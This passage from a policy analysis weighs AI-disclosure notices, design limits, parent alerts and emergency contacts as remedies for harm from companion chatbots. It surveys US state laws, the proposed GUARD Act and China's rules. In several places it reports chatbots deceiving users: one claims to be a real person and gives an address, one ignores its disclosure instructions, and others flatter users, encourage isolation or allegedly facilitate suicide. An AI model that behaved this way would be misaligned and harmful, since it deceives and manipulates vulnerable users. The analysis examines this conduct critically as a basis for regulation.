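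The two researchers also warn that reminders may distress isolated people. A lonely user can take comfort from a chatbot and still feel sad that it is artificial, which Campos-Castillo, drawing on recent research, calls a "bittersweet paradox". Participants in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) often struggled to reconcile their feelings with their awareness that the companion was mechanical, which the paper links to a similar paradox described by Li and Zhang in 2024. One person in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, who had no one else, felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI". Taenyun Kim, a doctoral student who studies and uses chatbots, told The State News that a reminder would be miserable to receive and would worsen the loneliness.

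The two studies reported sadness without mentioning a reminder from the operator, and Kim was making a prediction, so none of them can show how much distress a reminder would add. Campos-Castillo's most serious concern, which has less evidence behind it, is that telling suicidal users they cannot reach a companion in this reality might encourage them to try to join it in its own. Campos-Castillo cites press coverage of two teenagers who regularly talked to chatbots and had both repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks. The phrase comes from an online community interested in moving to alternate realities. Campos-Castillo acknowledges that the connection with chatbot use is unclear, and while the cases suggest how a reminder could do harm, they don't show that one has done so.

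### What experiments have found

No trial of repeated reminders seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest study tested a single label. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had students in Germany trade answers to personal questions with an unseen partner for about 15 minutes. The partner's answers came from either a person or a language model. The researchers told some participants that the partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of which it was.

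Labelling the partner as an AI slightly weakened the bond participants formed but did not prevent it. On a nine-point scale, participants who believed they had an AI partner rated their closeness at 3.72 after the exchange, compared with 4.17 for those who believed the partner was human, and they wrote shorter answers. Their closeness still grew by about one point over the exchange, compared with 1.2 points for the others.

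Participants gave shorter answers when they believed their partner was an AI, which is some evidence against the idea that people open up more when they know the listener is a machine, at least at a first meeting. In the conversations where everyone believed the partner was human, participants felt closer to the partner when the partner revealed more, but not significantly closer when they revealed more themselves. However, the researchers excluded anyone with mental health problems, while Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are worried about isolated people who have confided in the same chatbot for months. The experiment also compared people who believed they were talking to an AI with people who believed they were talking to a human, and did not test the effect of reminding someone who already knows.

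A much larger trial suggests that knowing they are talking to a chatbot is not enough to protect people. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a working paper on 12,365 French adults, half of whom had personal conversations with AI chatbots for 28 days while the rest carried on as normal. The chatbot group found the conversations pleasant, but by the end they reported more loneliness and less satisfaction with life than the control group, and they ate more meals alone. They presumably knew they were talking to a chatbot, since the researchers had asked them to do so. Osmonbekov also mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, so the effect may depend on the product and on who uses it.

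### When a reminder might help

A smaller trial gives a reason to think that reminders could work by changing how human-like the chatbot seems. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ overall in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity affected their relationships.

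The researchers asked the chatbot group 22 questions to measure anthropomorphism, including whether Replika could feel love or pain, whether it was conscious and whether it seemed machinelike or humanlike. People who wanted company more at the start anthropomorphised the chatbot more (a correlation of 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect match). Those who anthropomorphised it more thought it had affected their social lives more, for better or worse (a correlation of 0.52). In a statistical model, anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting company and reporting a social effect.

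Reminders should weaken the social effects of chatbots if anthropomorphism causes those effects and reminders reduce anthropomorphism, but neither premise is well established. Guingrich and Graziano randomised who used the chatbot, but not how human-like each person found it. People who expect a lot from a chatbot might both see more of a mind in it and report bigger effects. The effects were also self-reported, and anthropomorphism had no significant link to scores on a separate scale of social health.

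Even if the causal story is right, it supports reminders only where the social effects are harmful. In this trial, people who saw Replika as more human-like thought it had helped their relationships more, and the correlation had reached 0.71 by day 21. A reminder that worked might have taken a benefit away from them. The case for reminders is stronger where an intense attachment leads to suffering. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examines posts by people whose companions had changed or disappeared. It finds grief and heartbreak among those who strongly anthropomorphised their companions, and mostly frustration with the service among those who did so mildly. A user who saw the chatbot as less human from the start might have grieved less, though the depth of the relationship could explain both the anthropomorphism and the grief.

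Reminders may not reduce anthropomorphism at all. In *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, Reinecke argues that people have a deep tendency to treat fluent language as a sign of a mind, and doubts that an on-screen disclaimer is enough to counter it. Reinecke describes the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested the company's language model LaMDA as part of his job and became convinced that it was sentient. Lemoine already knew that LaMDA was software, so a notice saying so would have given him no new information.

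Reminding users of the people in their lives might work better than reminding them that they are talking to a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano cite Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci (2016), who found that reminders of social connections can reduce anthropomorphism. An operator could try a message that suggests calling a friend. For users who have nobody to call, that message would carry the same risk of distress that worries Laestadius and Campos-Castillo.

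### A persona that contradicts the label

A chatbot's replies can convince a user that it is human despite its label, as they probably did for Bue. A companion user may see hundreds of lines implying that a person is there and only one line of disclosure. Public Citizen's *Chatbots Are Not People* blames companies' design choices for chatbots that can pose as people. Some of the users in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) felt understood because their companions described invented life experiences that resembled the users' own. The German experiment suggests how effective invented experiences can be. Its language model answered as a series of fictional students, and its answers contained more personal disclosure than those of the real people. When participants believed the model was human, they felt closer to it than to a real person after the more intimate questions.

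Defenders of notices can reply that the chatbot's messages are at fault, and that the law can require those messages to be consistent with the label, as several state laws already do, at least for minors. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, recommends warm responses that remain honest about the system's non-human nature. The reply is a good answer to "I'm REAL", which was false, but it means that a label must be backed by rules about what the chatbot may say.

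People can also form romantic relationships with a chatbot that is honest about being an AI. One woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* began a romantic relationship with her companion after it ended an essay with "Thanks to my human partner," a phrase that was, if anything, a reminder that the companion was not human.

### A notice used as a shield

Critics also fear that operators will use a notice to avoid responsibility. Ben-Shahar and Schneider explain how this can happen in contract law. A US court can refuse to enforce an oppressive term if the business also dealt unfairly with the customer, for example by hiding the term. A business that disclosed the term in the required form can argue that it hid nothing, even if the customer understood none of it. An operator could similarly point out that a user with dementia had an AI label on the screen throughout. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also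 warn that legislators who pass a disclosure law may regard their work as done and avoid more effective measures that are politically harder.

Supporters of notice laws can answer that a legislature can write one that does not make compliance a defence, and that courts still have to decide whether a warning excuses an unsafe product. They can also point out that all twelve state companion laws require a suicide-prevention procedure as well, so requiring a notice evidently did not stop those legislatures from adding another safeguard.

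The critics' case is stronger for adults. Oduro observed in March 2026 that companion laws typically set no further limits on a chatbot's design except to protect minors, so an adult with dementia would usually get little besides the notice and the suicide procedure. This is consistent with the warning that disclosure crowds out stronger rules, but industry opposition and concern for adults' freedom of choice could have produced the same laws.

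## The case for restricting how chatbots are designed

Safety engineers use warnings as a last resort. If a machine could cut off someone's finger, they first try to redesign it so that it can't, then try to put a guard over the blade, and use a label only for whatever danger is left. Advocates of design limits want the same order of measures for chatbots. They argue that if some users cannot complete the five steps a notice requires, the law should remove the hazard.

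A design limit is a rule about a chatbot's messages or features that applies whatever the operator has told the user. It can protect someone who has forgotten the notice or never understood it, as well as someone like Shamblin, who knew that ChatGPT was a machine. But unlike a notice, which an adult can ignore, it takes choices away from everyone it covers, including adults who want a feature it removes.

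The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states that year, and several of those that passed regulate design as well as disclosure.

### What a limit can act on

The narrowest restriction stops a chatbot from claiming to be human. This helps users who have mistaken the chatbot for a person, because its replies no longer contradict the disclosure notice. But a user who asks "Are you real?" and gets a truthful answer still has to understand and remember it.

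Limits on simulated feelings cover declarations of love, excessive praise and pretended hurt when the user wants to leave. They are meant to weaken attachment, which people form even to companions they know are artificial.

Limiting chatbots' invitations to meet in person does not require the user to understand anything, because a user who is never given an address has no meeting place to travel to.

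Legislators can also restrict the features surrounding the conversation. Memory lets a companion chatbot bring up what the user confided last week, push notifications prompt the user to return, and long sessions leave less time for other people. Operators can reliably limit these features with ordinary software. The chatbot's claims and expressions of feeling are harder to control because a language model generates them, and its replies vary with the user's wording and the persona the operator has given it.

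The broadest limit is to keep minors out altogether.

### New York's twelve prohibited features

Governor Hochul, who had responded to Bue's death by urging every state to require disclosure, signed a design law on 28 October 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (S9051B, 2026) defines twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature.

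Eight of the twelve concern simulated companionship. The chatbot must not suggest that it is human, is alive or feels human emotions, or that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user. It must not present personal opinions, make emotional appeals, flatter the user, or ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings. It must not use personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before. The law also prohibits deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical nature, and lets the attorney general prohibit other features that simulate companionship. The remaining four cover promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging users to keep secrets or avoid help; putting engagement ahead of safety; and sexually explicit material.

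This law applies to far more chatbots than New York's notice law. It covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language, and it exempts a research or productivity tool only if the tool cannot respond on other topics. It therefore very likely covers general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. Alex Bores, who also defended reminders, sponsored the bill in the Assembly. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, he argued that lawmakers had to regulate developers to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's. The Raine family's allegations closely match two of the prohibited features, facilitating suicide and encouraging isolation.

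New York's test for deception also differs from the reasonable-person test in SB 243. In New York, messages are deceptive if they tend to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors", so an operator cannot defend itself by showing that most teenagers would not have been deceived.

Despite its title, the law also protects adults whose age the operator has not checked. The operator may offer the twelve features only to users it has determined, by an acceptable method, are not minors, and a user's own claim to be an adult is not enough. All twelve limits end once a user passes the check, so a 76-year-old man with dementia would lose their protection by proving his age.

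The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet from a children's advocacy group that supported the bill, says the attorney general's office helped write it.

### California's defaults, risk assessments and audits

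California restricts children's chatbots mainly through default settings and checks on the operator. Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", on 10 September 2026. Its enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including the notice required at least every three hours.

The law still requires a notice to children, but in a new form. An operator that admits children must have a way to tell a child, in language and a format appropriate to a child, that they are interacting with an AI, and must repeat the notice periodically during long conversations. The law no longer fixes an interval. It separately requires disclosures that are "reasonably calculated to be noticed and understood by a child", which addresses the first two of the five steps. SB 243's notice for chatbots that would mislead a reasonable person also remains for users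 of all ages.

The changeover seems to leave a six-month gap. In *Adam's Law*, a law-firm briefing, Eichen and Leong (2026) report that the statute takes effect on 1 January 2027 but most of the new obligations begin on 1 July. The enacted text does not delay the deletion of the old rules. Between those dates, California would therefore require a notice to a child only where the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person.

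From July, operators must by default turn off memory of past conversations and push notifications for children, and limit them to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The memory rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17, who can resume a stored conversation if the operator doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. The operator may also enable fuller memory for them if it has effective controls to stop the chatbot's safety measures from degrading.

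The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion. It must likewise try to prevent the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging emotional reliance, discouraging breaks or asking for money to keep the relationship going.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must assess its risks to children, including physical harm and severe psychological harm, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Independent auditors check compliance starting in 2029 and every two years after that, but operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Operators must also test their safety features with representative samples of children and parents by January 2028. This is a more direct way to check whether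 families can find and use the protections than having an official read the screen.

These rules apply to operators that admit children. An operator that does not check ages must give the children's protections to everyone.

The preference for defaults over prohibitions reflects an earlier dispute. In 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's companion chatbots. In his veto message, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, he called the interactions the bill addressed "abhorrent" but objected that it might "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". SB 1119 instead lets children use companion chatbots with restrictions that a parent can relax.

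### Rules for users of every age in Washington and Connecticut

Washington's governor signed the state's companion chatbot law on 24 March 2026, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires the operator to give every user a notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours during it. The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from claiming to be human, "including when asked", and from generating any output that conflicts with the notice.

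For minors, Washington shortens the interval to an hour and restricts a list of techniques for building or prolonging an emotional relationship, including imitating a romantic partner, simulating loneliness or guilt when a minor tries to leave, and encouraging a minor to withhold information from trusted adults. These extra duties apply if the operator knows the user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors.

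Washington's rule on chatbots' claims to be human protects all users, as does an almost identical rule in the enacted text of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). Tobey and colleagues nevertheless describe Washington as the state that goes furthest on such claims, because its rule covers all users. By contrast, according to Mayer Brown (2026), Oregon's prohibition on claiming to be human or sentient applies when the operator knows or has reason to believe that the user is a minor.

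Connecticut's law lets operators provide companion chatbots to minors if they have measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent listed behaviour, including romantic interaction and encouraging self-harm. The Connecticut Governor's Office announced the signing on 2 June in *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026). The rule is easy to misread because an earlier version was stricter. In May, DLA Piper (2026) argued that the law might work as a ban on chatbots for under-18s. Tobey and colleagues explain that the concern came from a test, absent from the signed law, that would have forbidden operators to offer minors a companion if it was reasonably foreseeable that the companion was capable of listed harmful interactions. That test would have been very hard to meet, since almost any language model is capable of a harmful reply.

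The enacted test is more workable, but its strength depends on what the industry's standards turn out to be. If most operators do little to prevent manipulation, a company could match them and still protect children poorly.

The table compares the four laws. In California, Washington and Connecticut, most limits on a chatbot's messages require reasonable or industry-standard measures, so a single forbidden reply is not automatically a violation. New York's law does not include that qualification.

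| What the limit acts on | New York | California | Washington | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be human | Minors and users whose age is unchecked | Children | All users | All users |
| Simulated feelings | Emotions, relationships and flattery, for the same users | Claimed emotions, romance and excessive praise, for children | Romance, excessive praise and pretended distress, for minors | Much as in Washington |
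| Invitations to meet | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Memory | No personal details from earlier sessions or more than 12 hours old | Off by default for children | No limit | No limit |
| Push notifications | Not named | Off by default for children | No prompting minors to return for emotional support | Much as in Washington |
| Session length | No limit | One hour at a time and two hours a day by default, for children | No limit | Tools for minors and parents to manage screen time |
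| Access by minors | Allowed without the twelve features | Allowed with protections | Allowed with protections | Allowed with industry-standard safeguards |

### The proposed federal ban for minors

The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would go further than any of these states by banning companies from providing AI companions to minors. It would also impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves. Its main protection for adults is a required notice to all users that the companion is not human and has no professional credentials, according to *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*, from Senator Blumenthal's office.

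The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026 (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). It went onto the Senate's calendar on 11 May, and BillSponsor lists no vote by the full Senate since. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the bill's language too broad.

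The House and Senate also disagree about how strict a children's online safety law should be. In August a Senate committee advanced four bills on addictive design and chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, while several senators called a package the House had already passed "toothless".

### Which limits would have helped Bue

Bue lived in New Jersey and died before any of these laws existed, so comparing them means imagining him talking to Billie in each of the four states after the laws take effect. The most important developments in the actual conversation were that the chatbot professed romantic feelings, assured him that it was real, and gave him an address.

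In Washington or Connecticut, Meta would have had to take reasonable measures to prevent Billie from claiming to be real. Meta could argue that "real" is ambiguous, but "I'm sitting here blushing" implies a human body, which conflicts with any notice that Billie is an AI. The romantic messages would have been legal because both states restrict simulated romance only for minors.

All three developments would probably have broken New York's S9051B if Meta had not checked Bue's age by an acceptable method. If such a check had confirmed that he was an adult, none would have broken it, and only the state's notice law, including its suicide procedure, would have protected him. In California, he would have had the children's protections only if Meta had applied them to everyone. None of the four laws gives adults extra protection because of cognitive impairment.

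If the chatbot had been barred from claiming to be human, Bue would have received a truthful answer each time he asked, but he would still have had to understand, believe and remember it. Barring it from inviting him to visit and giving him an address would not have depended on his doing any of those things. He might still have grown attached to Billie, but he would not have had an address to travel to.

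Yet none of the four laws mentions invitations to meet. The general rules in Washington and Connecticut could cover one, since an AI has no apartment for a user to visit. An operator could argue that an invitation from a labelled fictional character is part of a story and conflicts with nothing. Legislators could remove the doubt by prohibiting chatbots from proposing to meet users in person or giving an address as their own. This rule would have little effect on most users, though it would need an exception for fiction the user has clearly requested.

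Limits on memory, notifications or session length would probably have done little to protect Bue, because he and the chatbot exchanged only about a thousand words. Those limits are better suited to harm that builds up over months, like the harm the Raine family alleges.

### Evidence that design limits work

None of the four laws is in force yet, so the evidence is indirect. Informal tests show that operators cannot assume their chatbots will answer truthfully. Meta's personas still claimed to be real when Reuters tested them months after Bue's death, which suggests that a rule is needed. In another test, Bland AI's bot did not follow its disclosure instructions, which suggests that a line of instructions may not be enough to comply with such a rule.

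Neither test measured how often a chatbot gives a false answer. A useful test would ask the question in many wordings, including vague ones like Bue's, at different points in long conversations and with the companion's usual persona in place. Even a low failure rate could matter to someone who keeps asking. If a chatbot answered falsely 1% of the time, independently each time, a user who asked five times would have about a 5% chance of getting at least one false answer (1 − 0.99⁵). In practice, a chatbot that has claimed to be human once may well repeat the claim in the same conversation, so false answers would be concentrated in fewer conversations, where they would be more convincing.

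The German experiment, in which a language model answered as invented students, provides better evidence that simulated intimacy strengthens attachment. Limiting chatbots' invented experiences should therefore weaken the bond, though one short exchange cannot show what would happen to a lonely user who has confided in a companion for a year.

Character.AI came closer to testing a ban when it ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. A fall in teenagers' use of its service would be weak evidence of success, since they could enter a false age or move to a general-purpose assistant. It would be better to measure whether they became safer, lonelier or both, but the company is poorly placed to do this because it has turned them away. Researchers could learn more by comparing teenagers who used the service before the change with similar teenagers who did not.

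California's law should eventually produce its own evidence. Auditors must describe the tests operators ran to see whether their safeguards worked, and operators must publish a high-level summary of each audit. But the first audits of existing chatbots are not due until 2029, and the attorney general must keep any full report confidential.

### Free speech

A design limit can forbid messages outright, so a state cannot defend it under the easier *Zauderer* test, which covers factual disclosures. In the leading case on protecting children from interactive media, *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned the sale and rental of violent video games to minors. The Court held that games are protected speech and that the state had to show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children. Studies that found only a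 correlation were not enough. The Court struck down the law even though it let parents buy the games for their children, so parental overrides may not be enough to protect a chatbot law either.

Supporters can point out that a companion chatbot, unlike a video game that gives every player the same script, adapts to what a child confides and can discourage that child from seeking help. Court filings also quote chatbot conversations with users who died, which are more specific evidence than a correlation in a survey. But a few cases cannot establish how much harm flattery or simulated friendship causes to children in general, and a court that followed *Brown* would want evidence of that broader harm.

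Some of these limits would survive a court challenge better than others. A rule against chatbots claiming to be human is among the safest. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours, so the First Amendment can protect false statements. But under the lead opinion, governments can still punish lies told to obtain money or other valuable benefits. An operator comes close to doing this when its chatbot poses as a woman to keep a paying customer talking, but less so if the customer asked the chatbot to play a human character and knows that it is doing so.

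Rules on memory, notifications and session length apply whatever the conversation is about, and courts usually review such rules less strictly than rules that single out particular messages. New York's prohibition on personal opinions, by contrast, restricts messages because of what they express, and it covers a harmless view about a film as well as a manipulative appeal. A court might strike down that provision and leave the others in place, since the law makes them severable.

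Courts have also not decided whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, the federal judge in the lawsuit over the 14-year-old Florida boy's death declined to hold at that early stage that it does. The case then settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question. Even if the output is not the operator's speech, users may have a right to receive it, and *Brown* confirms that minors have First Amendment rights too.

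### Lost support, vague terms and over-blocking

Many users value simulated warmth, as Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial suggested. A companion that cannot express affection, ask how someone feels or remember yesterday's bad news may offer a lonely teenager much less comfort. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that many bills wrongly carry over age verification, content restrictions and bans from social media policy. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, so that children don't lose access to useful tools.

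Supporters can reply that most limits on warmth apply only to minors, for whom a state has more reason to intervene. They can also favor the limits that take the least away from lonely users. A companion can be kind and attentive without claiming to be human, inviting the user to visit or pretending to be hurt when the user leaves. The objection is stronger against New York's prohibition on remembering personal details than against Washington's rule on honesty.

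New York's memory rule could make a chatbot less safe. It prohibits using information about a user's mental or physical health from any previous session, with no exception for emergencies. If a teenager talked about suicide on Monday, the chatbot could not take that into account when the same teenager asked about painkillers on Tuesday. California avoids this problem by excluding information "necessary to ensure the child's safety" from its definition of memory. New York's attorney general can write regulations under the law, but amending it would fix the problem more reliably.

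Critics also complain that operators cannot tell what the laws forbid. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that New York's terms leave it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). Telling a child that an essay is excellent might be flattery or an accurate judgement. Before Washington's bill passed, the think tank Reason Foundation submitted comments, *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), that called compliance "a guessing game" and asked for objective requirements based on concrete product features.

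Some vagueness is hard to avoid, since a rule that listed every manipulative sentence would be easy to evade. US consumer law has long prohibited "unfair or deceptive" practices and left regulators and courts to develop the details. But a vague rule with a large penalty encourages companies to block anything doubtful. Legislators can write precise rules when they regulate features, as California's limits on session length and notifications show. California's phrase "disproportionate to the context" at least makes it clear to operators that deserved praise is acceptable.

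Over-blocking could affect tools that are not usually thought of as companions. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of the New York bill would cover homework tutors, language-learning software and accessibility applications. The final version still covers a tutor that can talk about other subjects, but does not prohibit it, since a tutor can explain fractions without claiming to be alive. However, New York also prohibits messages implying a professional relationship or an authority figure's role, and a program that calls itself "your maths teacher" arguably implies both. A drama student with an unverified account also could not have the chatbot play Juliet, because the law covers suggestions that the chatbot is a fictional human character.

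Operators that serve the whole country may apply the strictest state's rules everywhere or withdraw features from some states. CCIA (2026), a trade association for communications and technology firms, opposed the New York bill and warned that one state's rules can affect its members nationwide. This could help or harm users. If an operator responded to Washington's law by making its chatbot truthful in every state, a confused man in New Jersey would get an honest answer even if his own legislature did nothing. But if it responded to New York's law by asking every adult for proof of age, he might not benefit from the design limits.

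## The case for alerting a parent, carer or trusted contact

Proxy notification means telling a parent, carer or chosen contact about a user's risk. Its supporters argue that when a user can't use information, the operator should give it to someone who can. Bue's wife, Linda, for example, could probably have understood an AI label and acted on it, even if he couldn't.

An operator can involve a proxy in three ways. The simplest is to tell the proxy that the user is talking to an AI, and perhaps for how long. That could help correct a mistake like Bue's, because a relative can explain what the chatbot is, and explain again when the user forgets. The operator can also give the proxy controls, such as a time limit or a way to block a character. These work like design limits, but each family sets its own. Finally, the operator can alert the proxy to a crisis, such as a plan for suicide. An alert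 might have helped Adam Raine, who had every reason to know that ChatGPT was software.

A usage report needs only a record of when someone was online. To send a crisis alert, the operator has to scan private conversations and decide which are dangerous, so mistakes and intrusions on privacy are much more likely.

### California's parent alert

From 1 July 2027, SB 1119 will require operators that admit children to have a documented crisis protocol that includes referrals to a crisis service. Under the enacted text on GovBuddy, an operator that determines there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child must also notify a parent as soon as practicable or give the child a quick, direct connection to 988 (the US crisis line) or an equivalent, or both. The operator can use parental notification to meet this duty only if the child's account is linked to the parent's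 and the notification does not risk serious harm to the child.

An operator that notifies a parent must tell the child that it is doing so. It must also tell children with linked accounts in advance that a parent may hear about signs of risk.

The operator can choose the crisis line, so it can comply without telling a parent anything before the child comes to harm. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office on behalf of the bill's three authors, lists "provisions requiring notice to a parent" but does not mention that operators can choose the crisis line instead. The law firm briefing by Eichen and Leong describes both options.

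Under a separate provision, an operator that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot must notify a parent if practicable, unless it has already done so, and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. If the child received only the crisis line, this notice could be the first the parents hear from the operator. Families can sue over harm caused by a breach of the crisis protocol, but only public prosecutors can enforce the later notice requirement.

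Legislators had considered a much broader alert in AB 2023, a parallel bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), the April version would have required operators to notify a linked parent within 24 hours of any substantial risk of a "covered harm", including financial harm and severe emotional harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) gives the deadline as 12 hours by June. That alert could have reached the parents of a child who was becoming dependent on a companion chatbot but had never mentioned suicide. It would also have told parents far more about their children's private conversations, and probably raised many more false alarms.

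The crisis line is available to a child whose account is not linked, or whose parents are causing the distress, and it connects the child to someone whose job is to help. But the child has to use it, and a teenager who wants to hide a plan may not. A parent who receives an alert can act without the child's cooperation.

SB 1119 also gives families a reason to link their accounts. Until a parent links them, the default time limits stay fixed, so a teenager who wants longer sessions has to involve a parent. Operators must promote parental controls, which must include a way to cut off access for a child under 16.

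### What companies offer parents

OpenAI has had a parent alert since September 2025. *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish page of OpenAI's announcement, explains that a parent and a teenager can link their accounts if either accepts the other's invitation. The parent can then set quiet hours, or turn off memory, voice or image generation. If OpenAI's software detects signs that the teenager may be considering self-harm, a small, trained team reviews the case. If the team sees acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text and phone notification. A teenager can unlink the account, but the parent finds out.

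OpenAI has since widened the alerts. In July 2026 it began telling parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. In August it added alerts about eating disorders and launched ChatGPT for Teens. The teen version applies automatically to users who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Teenagers can therefore get it without a parent doing anything, but the alerts still require a linked parent account.

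Character.AI's main tool for parents, introduced in March 2025, is a weekly email showing how long a teenager spends on the service and with which characters. It does not include the conversations, so a parent can notice heavy use but not a crisis. Meta announced in October 2025 that parents would be able to turn off one-to-one chats with its AI characters, block individual characters and see the topics their teenagers discussed. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready.

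The best test of these alerts so far is discouraging. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT before and after the launch of the teen version. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and spent 15 minutes talking about harming herself. On another account, a tester wrote about needing a plan "to end it" during a 30-minute conversation. Even conversations lasting an hour produced no alert.

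Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Two alerts in 450 prompts is not a detection rate, since several prompts can belong to one conversation and some may not have warranted an alert. The results from the long conversations are harder to explain. OpenAI's reviewers might have suspected that they were reading a test, but a real 13-year-old with a new account could look much the same. Common Sense Media does not habitually oppose OpenAI, and the two jointly proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots earlier in 2026.

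The test could not measure false alarms, which OpenAI admits will happen. Suppose a million teenagers have linked accounts and 1,000 of them are in serious danger in a given month. Software that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag 900 teenagers correctly and 9,990 by mistake. Human reviewers can remove most of the mistakes, but reviewers who are more reluctant to frighten a family for nothing will also dismiss more of the 900 real cases. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would rather alert a parent than stay silent. The missed alerts suggest that its system instead errs towards silence, at least for new accounts.

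Alerts can reach only parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's, and OpenAI's 2025 announcement gives no figure for how many families it expected to link them. If a fifth of teenage users had linked accounts, even perfect detection would leave the parents of the other four-fifths uninformed. No one appears to have published a study of whether teenagers are safer after an alert.

### China's emergency contacts

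China requires operators to ask adults for an emergency contact as well. On 27 December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services (Cyberspace Administration of China, *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见*, 2025). The draft would have required minors and older users to name a guardian or emergency contact when they registered. Operators would have had to notify an older user's contact promptly of any danger to the user's life, health or property. The draft would also have banned operators from offering older people a chatbot that imitated their relatives.

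If any user stated a plan for suicide or self-harm, a human employee would have had to take over the conversation, and the operator would have had to reach the user's guardian or emergency contact. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse.

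The final rules, in force since 15 July 2026, no longer include the human takeover or the ban on imitating an older user's relatives, according to a Japanese translation, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The article on older users now requires operators to guide them towards healthy use, display prominent risk warnings and respond promptly to their questions and requests for help. It does not mention emergency contacts.

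Older users can still have an emergency contact because the rule now covers everyone. Under Article 12, operators must require each user to give their age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. Under Article 13, the operator must intervene and promptly reach that person if a user clearly shows that they are in an extreme situation, such as suicide or self-harm, or is suffering a major financial loss. Parents of minors must also be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of use, block characters and limit spending.

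The final text extends emergency contacts to younger adults, including those with a brain injury or early dementia, but narrows the trigger for older people. The draft might have required an operator to recognize a danger to his health when Bue, a confused 76-year-old, planned to travel alone at night. The final text probably would not, because he showed no sign of suicidal intent or of losing a large sum of money.

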